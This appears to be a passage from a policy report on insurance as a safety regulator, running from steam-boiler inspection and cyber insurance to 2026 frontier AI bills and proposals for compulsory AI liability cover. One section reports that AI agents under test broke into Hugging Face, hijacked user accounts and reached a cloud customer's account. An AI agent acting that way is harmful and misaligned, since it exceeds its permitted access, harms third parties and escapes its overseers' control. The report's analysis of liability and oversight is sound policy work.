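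State laws now give these inspectors an official role. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Classification of inspectors; qualifications; examinations; inspector's commission*, insurance companies' inspectors report their findings to the state's chief inspector, just as government inspectors do. In Tennessee, either a state or an insurance inspector can inspect a boiler for its certificate, according to the Tennessee Department of Labor's *Can Deputy state Inspectors or Special insurance Inspectors perform the same certificate inspection*. The state charges for its own inspectors' visits but not for the insurers', and only state inspectors can do the first inspection of new equipment that needs an installation permit. The Maine Legislature requires authorised inspectors to remain employed by a boiler insurance company and bars the state from paying them.

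An insurer's inspector is under pressure to please the customer, but the insurer also has a reason to be strict because it must pay if a boiler that passed inspection explodes. Even strict inspections are not infallible. Farm Collector reprints an *American Machinist* report on an insured boiler in Rochester, New York, that exploded within five minutes of an inspector's arrival and killed him. He had come to check the gauges and safety valves, and the insurer had examined the inside of the boiler some time before.

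The best evidence for the inspections is the number of defects they found. Between 1906 and 1915, inspectors recorded about 1.69 million boiler defects and classed 184,240 of them as dangerous. In 1915 alone, they found 453 dangerously overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. If only one in a hundred of the dangerous defects had led to an explosion, the country would have had about 184 more explosions a year. But the inspectors themselves decided which defects were dangerous, and owners would have repaired some of them anyway.

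National accident figures do not show a benefit in Hartford's first two decades. By the company's account, a boiler exploded almost every four days in the 1850s, or about 90 times a year. Hartford's records for 1880 listed 170 explosions, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. A boiler handbook of the period, *Steam*, reported 198 explosions in 1887 and a ten-year average of about the same.

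British figures also rose after inspection began, as Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, shows:

| Decade | Recorded explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1830s | 42 | 77 |
| 1840s | 104 | 209 |
| 1850s | 248 | 486 |
| 1860s | 483 | 710 |

Part of the increase in recorded deaths came from better record-keeping and wider use of steam. But Bartrip finds that between about 1840 and 1869 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines. Many owners ran boilers at higher pressures without understanding them. Some put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure further. A factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of a set of boilers.

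These totals combine insured and uninsured boilers, so we cannot tell from them whether the insured ones were safer. That would require comparing explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers of similar age and use. Evidence from locomotives hints that the inspections mattered more than the insurance. Locomotive boilers were mostly uninsured and exploded unusually often. Fitch saw a noticeable drop in explosions after the federal government began to require approval of their design, construction and inspection, although he had only a year or two of figures.

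Insurers' inspectors probably prevented many explosions, especially where the alternative was no inspection. The evidence does not show that they did better than competent public inspectors would have.

### Testing laboratories paid for by insurers

Insurers can also improve safety by testing products before their customers buy them. Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Weil (2026) writes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that fire insurers backed it because they needed to know which electrical equipment was likely to burn down the buildings they covered. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on measures such as how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

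A shared laboratory lets car insurers split the cost of crash tests. If one insurer paid for the tests alone, its rivals would benefit from the safer cars without contributing. Trout credits car insurers with developing crashworthiness tests long before the federal road-safety agency did, and with lobbying to make airbags compulsory.

Weil, a law professor who favours compulsory insurance for AI developers, argues that testers funded by insurers are honest because the insurers lose money if a rating is wrong. Manufacturers now pay for Underwriters Laboratories' tests, but Weil thinks the system still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it could hurt, so they want a mark they can trust. On this reasoning, a tester paid by the manufacturer would be less reliable for a product that mainly endangers bystanders.

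His argument is about the testers' incentives, not how many fires or deaths they prevented. Product tests also leave out much of what a licensing authority needs to know. A car's crash rating does not measure how well the owner drives, but a boiler inspector can see whether an operator has weighed down the safety valve with a brick.

### Cyber insurance: questionnaires in place of inspections

Cyber insurers tried to improve their customers' safety with much less inspection. Their policies cover losses from data breaches, ransomware and other computer incidents. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, the market grew after a 2002 California law made companies disclose breaches of personal data, which led to lawsuits. They cite a 2015 survey in which breached companies spent an average of $1.07m on legal costs, $990,000 on investigating the breach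 and $170,000 on notifying people.

In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to grow the cybersecurity insurance market. The government expected insurers to learn from their claims which safeguards worked, require them as a condition of cover, and offer discounts to companies that used them. Because insurers renew policies every year, they could also update their requirements faster than a regulator.

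Schwarcz, an insurance-law scholar, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue that little of this happened. Most insurers still assess customers through long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data or uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it set up the encryption badly or left some old accounts without the second check. A technical assessment could find these faults, but brokers and customers press insurers to keep their checks light, and a demanding insurer risks losing business to a more lenient one.

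Because insurers learn so little from the answers, most base premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company that improves its security may therefore pay the same premium as before, which is the fixed-premium case in Shavell's theory.

Insurers also learn less from claims than the government hoped. After a breach, the insurer often provides a lawyer to oversee the investigation. The lawyer may not want anyone to record or share which safeguards failed, because people suing the company could use that information against it. The insurer may therefore pay the claim without finding out whether multi-factor authentication was switched on. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that insurers often lack good evidence about which of their required safeguards work best.

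British boiler insurers had an interest in preventing explosions. Until the 1880s, only a coroner's inquest investigated an explosion, and only if someone had died. In 1869, an official of the National Boiler Insurance Company proposed making engineers' evidence compulsory at these inquests, partly because the findings would help prevent later explosions. He also hoped that fewer explosions would keep the government from intervening.

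Past claims are a poor guide to future cyberattacks, because attackers change their methods when defences improve. In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware claims surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurance may also attract some of these attacks. Trout compares ransomware with kidnapping, where a criminal who knows the victim is insured can be more confident of a large ransom.

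Multi-factor authentication is the strongest counter-example. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making it standard in the 2010s, when they became nervous about attacks whose risk they could not assess. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it. A condition of cover can work even if the premium does not reflect risk, because a company that needs insurance has to comply. Such conditions work best for safeguards that are cheap, well defined and hard to misreport. Multi-factor authentication is cheap and well defined, but not hard to misreport. Companies also had their own reasons to adopt it as attacks increased, so insurers probably deserve only part of the credit.

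Insurers can price a risk well enough to stay in business without reducing it. Trout notes that cyber insurers paid out 32.4% of their premiums in claims in 2017, below the normal 40% to 60%, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks happened that year. NotPetya alone caused $3bn of insured losses. He takes the low payout as evidence that insurers had priced large attacks fairly well. But ransomware attacks surged only two years later, and even an accurate average price gives a customer no reason to improve its own security.

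Later work has not settled the matter. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and still did not develop the means to verify customers' safeguards. An employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, replying to Schwarcz and Wolff on the Institute for Law & AI's website, defends a larger role for insurers but considers box-ticking a real danger.

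Schwarcz and Wolff explain convincingly why cyber insurers have little influence over security. That influence is harder to measure, because companies kept most incidents secret. In 2022, ten years after a roundtable left data collection to insurers, Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government.

### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Scholars have long disputed whether insurers make their customers safer through pricing, inspection and policy terms, an idea known as regulation by insurance. Trout cites one article for the supporters' examples and another for the sceptics'. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers to regulators, because both have to estimate harm and decide which precautions are worthwhile. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz,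 who also co-wrote the cyber articles, replied that insurers often have neither the ability nor the incentive to do this.

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers have several reasons to make their customers safer, even though safer customers need less insurance. Once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed price, it keeps whatever it saves on claims. Lower risk also lets it offer cheaper policies and win customers from its rivals. Large companies may choose an insurer for its safety advice, and a customer's willingness to accept that advice can help the insurer identify lower-risk customers.

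Abraham and Schwarcz reply that competition can take these gains away. If an insurer pays to make a factory safer, a rival can offer the factory a lower premium the next year without having paid for the improvements. They also do not count deductibles as regulation by insurance, since a deductible is only the part of a loss the policy does not cover. Trout disagrees, because even a small deductible can change behaviour more than its size suggests.

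Each side can point to examples, several of which Trout collects:

- Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were safer than average to begin with, and became 30% safer still.
- Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found strong evidence that having car insurance made drivers less careful.
- Baker and Griffith (2006) found that insurers of company directors often did little to prevent corporate wrongdoing.
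- Talesh (2015) found that insurers covering workplace discrimination claims mainly taught employers how to avoid being sued.

An insurer that attracts careful drivers will have fewer claims even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Jin and Vasserman's study is especially useful because it separates this effect from changes in how people drive. The drivers in the study also became safer after monitoring began.

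Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree mainly about how often. Even the sceptics think specialised insurers can be effective. For a regulator deciding whether to require cover, the average effect across all insurance matters less than whether the market in question resembles one where insurers' monitoring has worked.

### When monitoring pays

According to Trout, insurers are more likely to reduce harm when they have a few large customers and high policy limits, specialise in the industry or are mutuals, face little competition, and cover a risk for which liability is clear.

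High limits matter because an insurer pays for monitoring only if it expects to save more on claims than the monitoring costs. For example, if a $50,000 technical test would reduce the yearly chance of a claim for the full policy limit by 0.1 percentage points for three years, the insurer would save money only if the limit were above about $16.7 million, ignoring discounting.

| Policy limit | Expected saving per year | Saving over three years | Does the insurer pay for the test? |
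|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $10,000 | $30,000 | No |
| $30m | $30,000 | $90,000 | Only if it expects to keep the customer for at least two years |
| $100m | $100,000 | $300,000 | Yes |

Insurance professionals told Trout that policies above about $100m receive much more attention than smaller ones. One large policy is also cheaper to supervise than many small ones that add up to the same amount.

The middle row shows why competition can discourage monitoring. If a rival takes the customer after one year, the first insurer has spent $50,000 to save $30,000. An insurer with no competitors can expect to keep the benefit, and Trout cites research in which monopoly insurers spent more on preventing losses. Scholars offer a similar explanation for kidnap insurance, where a small group of insurers has worked to keep coverage from encouraging kidnapping.

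According to Trout, nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, whose customers share any savings. A specialised insurer owned by outside investors can also develop expertise, as American Nuclear Insurers has done by employing engineers to inspect reactors.

Clear liability matters because an insurer can cut its costs either by preventing harm or by making it harder for victims to sue. Hiding evidence of carelessness can save money when a court has to decide whether a company was negligent, but there is less to gain from it when the company is liable regardless of fault. Negligence rules also create a problem for a monopoly insurer that funds safety research. Courts often judge a company by its industry's usual practice, so research that raised that standard could make the insurer's other customers easier to sue.

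Boilers and cyber insurance meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Steam boilers | Cyber insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Few, large customers | No; insurers covered many small plants | Mostly no, though a few insurers write large policies |
| High limits | No at first; about $5,000 per boiler was normal | Mostly no; many policies also exclude catastrophes |
| Specialised or mutual insurer | Yes; Hartford concentrated on boilers | Mostly no; insurers have relied on outside firms for technical assessments |
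| Clear liability | Less important at first, because policies covered the owner's own property | No; lawsuits give companies a reason to limit what they record |
| Little competition | Yes for Hartford's first 17 years; 13 companies by about 1916 | No; insurers avoid checks that might drive customers away |

Cyber insurance fails most of the tests, as Trout's theory would predict. The few insurers that write large cyber policies do invest in modelling and loss prevention, which is also consistent with his theory.

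Boiler insurance fits this pattern less well, because early insurers inspected even though they had many small customers and low limits. They kept spending half of their premiums on inspection after competition arrived. One likely reason is that customers wanted the inspections themselves. As Fitch pointed out, a manufacturer gains more from preventing an explosion than from being paid for one. Another is that inspections were cheap. If half of the $40 premium in Hartford's early example went to inspection, checking two boilers cost $20 a year.

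A cyber insurer can seldom afford an equally thorough check. Trout puts typical premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, so a $10m policy brings in $5,000 to $50,000 a year. The $50,000 test in the example would use up all of the highest premium in that range. Even a good test would go out of date as the company changed its systems and attackers changed their methods, while a boiler usually corrodes slowly enough for an inspector to catch the damage on the next visit.

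The cost to an insurer of recognising danger may therefore matter as much as any condition on Trout's list. Michigan's tank insurers and the sureties behind Texas's oil-well bonds had many small customers and low limits, but they could judge applicants from a tank's age or an operator's record. Environmental damage fell in both states.

Research on pollution insurance in China is less encouraging. Trout cites Chen and colleagues (2022) for evidence that insurance can worsen firms' environmental performance, and Shi and colleagues (2023) for evidence of a weak improvement at best. He suggests that insurance does little about frequent, minor pollution but reduces catastrophic pollution, and he counts leaks from storage tanks as catastrophic. The Michigan figures do not support that classification, since the state had hundreds of fairly cheap leaks a year, so Michigan's experience is weak evidence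 about how insurers would handle a rare disaster.

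## Frontier AI in 2026: the law, the licences and the insurance on offer

No known American law requires frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to hold an operating licence or prove that they could pay for the harm their models cause. The leading bills would not require insurance or a bond either. It is less certain whether any other country has such requirements. China's government has announced measures to make AI insurance more available and affordable, but CSIS describes these as help for businesses that buy cover, not a duty on developers.

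American lawmakers have concentrated on safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. Some of their schemes include a filing or an inspection, and a legislature could require proof of cover as part of it.

### The FRONTIER Act's filing and its licensed verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to a licensing system. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, and it went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

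| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50m and at least $1bn spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; file a disclosure statement |
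| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier |

Under the bill, a large developer would have to file a disclosure statement, renew it every year and pay a fee in order to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement would identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, but would not cover its assets or insurance. Because the bill sets no test that an applicant could fail, this is registration rather than licensing. Congress could make it a financial condition by requiring the statement to include a certificate of insurance.

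The penalty would then need to rise. The fine for operating without a current statement would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65m a year. If a developer paid 1% of the policy limit, as launch companies did in 2012, $1bn of cover would cost $10m a year, so paying the fine would be cheaper. The bill's general penalty of up to $1m a day might also apply, but the text is unclear on this.

The bill does require a licence for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers' safety. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them after finding that they were independent of the AI industry. An IVO would have access to a very large developer's unredacted records and would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.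 The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1bn of property damage, in one of several listed ways.

An IVO would do some of the work of an insurer's inspector. But while a boiler insurer had to pay for the explosion if it passed an unsafe boiler, the bill makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. An IVO that approved an unsafe model could still lose its licence.

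Unlike insurers, IVOs would also ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could pass even if it put outsiders at considerable risk, while an insurer would charge for that risk however useful the model was.

Insurers could still use an IVO's findings, but they would have to get them from the developer. The full reports would go to the developer and the government, and the public would see a redacted version. An insurer could make the full report a condition of cover.

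The tiers are a poor match for the need for insurance. A company could qualify as large with little more than $50m of revenue in three years, after spending $1bn on development. It might be unable to pay the damages from even a modest disaster, yet only the very large companies, which are more likely to have the money, would need an IVO. The regulator could not use its emergency power just because a developer's cover had lapsed, since that power applies only to imminent catastrophic risk.

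Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has shared its own draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term catastrophic risk. Under the policy framework behind the draft, the rules would cover companies that develop very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research. Baker Botts' summary mentions no insurance requirement, and the draft may change before anyone introduces it.

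### What the states could require

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Representative Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws this clause targets.

Insurance is not on the list, so a state might still be able to require it. But the auditing category includes any rule on catastrophic risk that makes a developer obtain certification or "other approval" before releasing a model. A duty only to hold a $1bn policy would therefore be more likely to survive than a duty to pass an insurer's safety inspection, although the inspection is the part of an insurance requirement most likely to prevent harm.

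New York has the most suitable regulator. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* puts the Department of Financial Services in charge and sets the threshold for a large developer at $500m of revenue in the previous calendar year. The department also supervises the state's insurers, so it already has staff who can judge whether an insurer could pay a large claim. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

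The governor approved California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, confirms the signing and describes the scheme as voluntary. Some other accounts have said that the bill failed.

By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating IVOs. The law does not require developers to hire an IVO or buy insurance. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit does not settle the case. A liability insurer might value that evidence enough to require an audit before selling a policy. Developers that needed insurance would then have to be audited, although no law yet requires developers to buy it.

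### Who would owe compensation

A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so the value of compulsory insurance depends on who is liable. In April 2026 no federal law defined responsibility for an AI disaster, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Victims would rely mainly on state law and usually have to prove that a company was negligent or its product defective. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), Clyde & Co expects responsibility to remain with the organisations that develop, deploy or control an AI system, even when the system acts autonomously.

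Contracts shift much of this risk to developers' customers. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at the fees a customer paid in the previous twelve months. A company that pays $50,000 a year and loses $5m could recover at most 1% of its loss. OpenAI and some other developers protect customers against intellectual-property claims, but not against claims for injury, fraud or cyberattacks. The cap does not bind bystanders who never signed the contract, so they could sue for the full loss.

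Recent bills would change the law in opposite directions. Suppose a terrorist uses a frontier model to develop a biological weapon that kills 120 people, and the model's developer was careless but not reckless.

| Rule | What victims must establish, besides a link between the model and the deaths |
|---|---|
| Existing state law | Negligence or a defect |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Intent or recklessness, so this claim fails if the developer met the bill's publication rules |
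| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill | A defect, with wider grounds for finding one |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Nothing more |

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect developers from liability if they had published a transparency report and published and followed a safety plan. As introduced in February, the bill covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1bn of damage. OpenAI supports it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

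The threshold is perverse because a careless developer could owe compensation to 99 victims but nothing to 100. The bill would also remove most of the value of compulsory insurance. The developer would remain liable for disasters it caused intentionally or recklessly, but insurers commonly exclude deliberate harm. Victims could therefore have no claim that the insurer had to pay, even if the developer held a valid policy.

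The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, has drafted two model bills. One, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model and rule out the defence that the model acted on its own. It would also make developers keep test results and incident records for six years, and let a court draw conclusions against a company that failed to produce them. In cyber insurance, fear of lawsuits has discouraged companies from recording what went wrong. The Act's record-keeping rule would give AI developers a reason to keep the evidence that insurers need.

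The second bill, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, without proof of fault or defect. It would apply where a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1bn of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The product liability bill contains no insurance requirement, and the summary of the strict liability bill mentions none. Either bill could therefore leave a developer liable for far more than its assets could cover.

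Strict liability would also last much longer than an ordinary policy. A developer that released a model's weights, the numerical values others need to run it, would be responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years afterwards. Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue. If weights released in January 2027 caused a disaster in January 2032, victims could sue until at least January 2038. A developer with claims-made insurance would need to keep renewing it for eleven years.

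### Exclusions from ordinary policies

Most businesses' insurance policies do not mention AI, and insurers and their customers generally assume that AI losses are covered. CSIS expects this to change, citing a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies by April 2026. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Since 1 January, insurers have been able to add a standard generative AI exclusion to general liability policies. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's allegation alone could be enough to remove cover.

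CSIS calls this "regulation by withdrawal", but insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG obtained one and has no current plans to use it. The approval rate therefore measures how many insurers are preparing to withdraw rather than how many customers have lost cover.

An analysis published by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI loss with eight types of corporate policy. Of the 112 combinations, it rated 13 as available, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded. These figures make cover look scarcer than it is, because they include losses that a policy was never meant to cover, such as a patent claim under an employment policy. The losses that insurers still covered included bodily injury and damage to physical property, the harms that most concern a safety regulator, although the new general liability exclusions could remove some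 of that cover.

Insurers have good reasons for caution. The Geneva Association judged that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Two of them concerned the largest possible loss and the insurer's inability to see how customers use AI. CSIS describes the third inconsistently, as the frequency of losses in one passage and their average size in another. Known losses range from the C$812 that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's mistake to the $1.5bn that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case.

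The hardest problem may be that one fault could cause thousands of claims. Suppose insurers sell $25m policies to 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a full claim. If the claims are independent, insurers can expect about ten a year, costing $250m. If every company relies on the same model and all the claims come from one defect in it, insurers pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $25bn in the other. The average yearly cost is the same, and a year's premiums would cover the independent claims, but a $25bn loss would bankrupt the insurers.

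Some insurers sell AI cover. CFC added it explicitly to seven product lines in June 2026. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, which gives it much better information than a questionnaire would. These specialist policies pay at most $25m to $50m per customer. That may suit a company that uses AI in its business, but it would cover only 2.5% to 5% of a $1bn disaster.

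CSIS wants the government to give insurers more information by licensing IVOs and creating a national database of AI incidents. For the largest losses, it proposes a federal backstop that Congress would prepare now and introduce in stages. The database would help insurers price common failures, but it would contain few or no disasters on the scale the FRONTIER Act describes.

### What the largest developers carry

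OpenAI has cover of up to $300m for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. That is less than the $500m policy at a large American reactor site, and would pay for less than a third of the damage from any disaster above $1bn. An Aon executive said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover frontier model providers.

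CSIS estimates that the claims against developers are roughly ten times their insurance cover, but much of its evidence comes from copyright lawsuits. Insurers' reluctance to pay for disputes over training data does not show how much cover they would sell for deaths, injuries or cyberattacks. A regulator would need separate quotes for those risks before deciding how much cover developers could reasonably buy.

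OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captive insurers. Because a captive brings in outside money only through reinsurance, a licensing authority would need to examine its assets and reinsurance, not just the policy limit.

### The Hugging Face breach as an insurance claim

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The same agents also got into a customer's account at the cloud company Modal, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), also in Claims Journal, reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts as early as May.

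No reliable figure for the total loss is public. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100m of computing power to develop better defences (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). That request was for future research, so it is weak evidence of what the breach cost. In November, Baker Botts noted that no incident reported by the leading AI companies had caused more than $1bn of damage or widespread deaths. The breach therefore appears to fall well below the financial thresholds in SB 3444 and the strict liability bill, so who pays would depend on ordinary liability law.

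A public interest law group, rather than Hugging Face, asked a California court on 29 September to hold OpenAI liable (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The group also wants an order to prevent a repeat, and OpenAI says the case is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A liability policy might pay OpenAI's legal costs, but usually not the cost of changing its practices to obey a court order.

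Several kinds of policy could respond to a breach like this. The exact terms of the companies' policies are not public.

| Policy | Loss it might cover | Likely point of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's cyber policy | Investigation, repairs and notifying users | Whether an AI agent's intrusion meets the policy's definition of an attack |
| Cyber policies of Modal's customer and affected users | Their own costs | The same, and whether the loss exceeds the deductible |
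| OpenAI's cyber or technology liability policy | Claims by Hugging Face and others | Whether the policy covers harm from OpenAI's own testing |
| OpenAI's reported $300m AI cover | Possibly the same claims | Terms unknown |
| OpenAI's general liability policy | Injury or damage to physical property | Whether there was any, and whether an AI exclusion applies |
| OpenAI's directors' and officers' policy | Claims that executives managed the risk badly | Whether anyone brings such a claim |

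Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* argues that standard cyber liability policies assume negligence by an identifiable person or company, and that a self-directed agent does not fit this pattern. But a claimant could still allege ordinary negligence by arguing that OpenAI's staff failed to contain the agents. Jacobs reported that some security researchers blamed human error in how the test was set up.

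The earlier incidents could cause OpenAI more difficulty. The lawsuit alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control before July. Insurers often refuse claims that arise from a problem the customer knew about and did not disclose when it bought the policy. If OpenAI renewed its cover between May and July, its insurer might ask who knew about the hijacked accounts and when. The oil-spill Convention bars insurers from refusing victims' claims because of such concealment, but no comparable rule protects people harmed by an AI developer.

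Victims' own insurers have to decide whether an autonomous agent's actions trigger cover, and Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* warns that existing policies may not make this clear. The law firm recommends that insurers ask whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system and what stops the system from exceeding its permitted access. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* advises companies to check whether their policies cover harm their own AI does to others, and whether insurers will want evidence of controls.

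These questions would help an insurer only if it checked the answers, which cyber insurers seldom do. The insurer would need the developer's permission to test models before release.

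## Proposals to make AI developers carry cover

An insurer can insist on testing a developer's models only if the developer needs its policy, and American law does not yet create that need. Several writers have proposed ways to create it, but they disagree about who should back a developer financially (insurers, investors, rival developers or the government) and how much that backing would make AI safer.

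### Trout's compulsory cover for catastrophes

In 2024 Trout proposed a liability scheme modelled on the one for American reactors. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the threat involved (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The developer's liability would be:

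- strict, although the developer could still argue that a claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it;
- exclusive, so victims would claim only from the developer, as they do from a reactor's operator;
- limited, so the developer would owe nothing above a fixed cap.

Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay its victims. Trout would set the cap well above a developer's likely assets and make insurance compulsory, so that even with the cap, victims could collect more than they can now. He also argues that a cap far above, say, $200bn would make companies build less AI without making them more careful. He offers that figure as an example and does not derive it. He later thought that the most any company could buy from commercial insurers was about $20bn, so the government would have to stand behind most of a $200bn cap. He envisages public reinsurance or indemnity for risks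 that insurers cannot bear.

In 2025 Trout worked out the insurance duty in more detail by contrasting two designs.

| Design choice | The mandate he advises against | The mandate he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophic risks |
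| Policy limit | About $100m | About $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for failures of critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction or widespread failures of AI agents |
| Accepted insurers | Any, including captives | Only those with a high financial rating, such as an A from the agency AM Best; no captive that insures only its parent |
| Likely result | Insurers compete on price and wait for claims to teach them the risk | The ordinary market fails, and developers or insurers have to form a pool |

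Trout's view of the market comes from informal conversations with insurers he does not name, not from price quotes. He thinks a few specialist insurers might sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. He expects that nobody would sell cover well above $500m. A rate of 6% to 10% is at least twelve times the rate for a typical cyber policy, and a $300m policy would cost $18m to $30m a year. A $2bn policy would cost $120m to $200m a year if anyone sold it on the same terms.

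Trout expects the market to fail, so he wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear utilities did with NEIL. If they refused, the government could create a joint underwriting association, a pool that insurers must join. The mutual should be cheaper because it would return its surplus to members, and developers could lend it their engineers. But five developers each paying 10% of a $2bn limit would contribute $1bn a year, so the mutual would need two years without a claim to save enough for one full payout. Until then it would depend on capital from its members or on reinsurance.

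The judgment-proof problem is only a small part of Trout's case. He considers it extremely unlikely that a $20bn judgment would bankrupt Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. He worries more that developers are racing for market share and each leaves safety research to the others, because rivals share the benefits. The company most willing to race ahead may also underestimate the danger most. A premium would make that company pay now for the risk of a disaster it does not expect.

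Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and provide AI cover. A mandate would probably enlarge the company's market. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), he states that he completed the research before joining and that the company did not pay for it. Readers can check his economic arguments but not the private soundings.

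### Weil's insurers in place of hired verifiers

Weil wants insurers to take over the work that current proposals give to independent verification organizations. Ball (2025) suggests in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that private bodies certify developers that opt in, and that these developers gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A Connecticut law passed in spring 2026 sets up a pilot with up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully shield it.

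Weil objects that the developer would usually choose and pay its own verifier. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop for a favourable rating. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but only if it could check the verifier's technical judgement. A government able to do that would have less reason to use private verifiers.

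Under Weil's scheme, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. The insurer would decide what a developer had to do to obtain the policy, and could hire an independent firm to evaluate the developer's models. That firm would work for a client that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. Buying the policy would not give the developer legal immunity.

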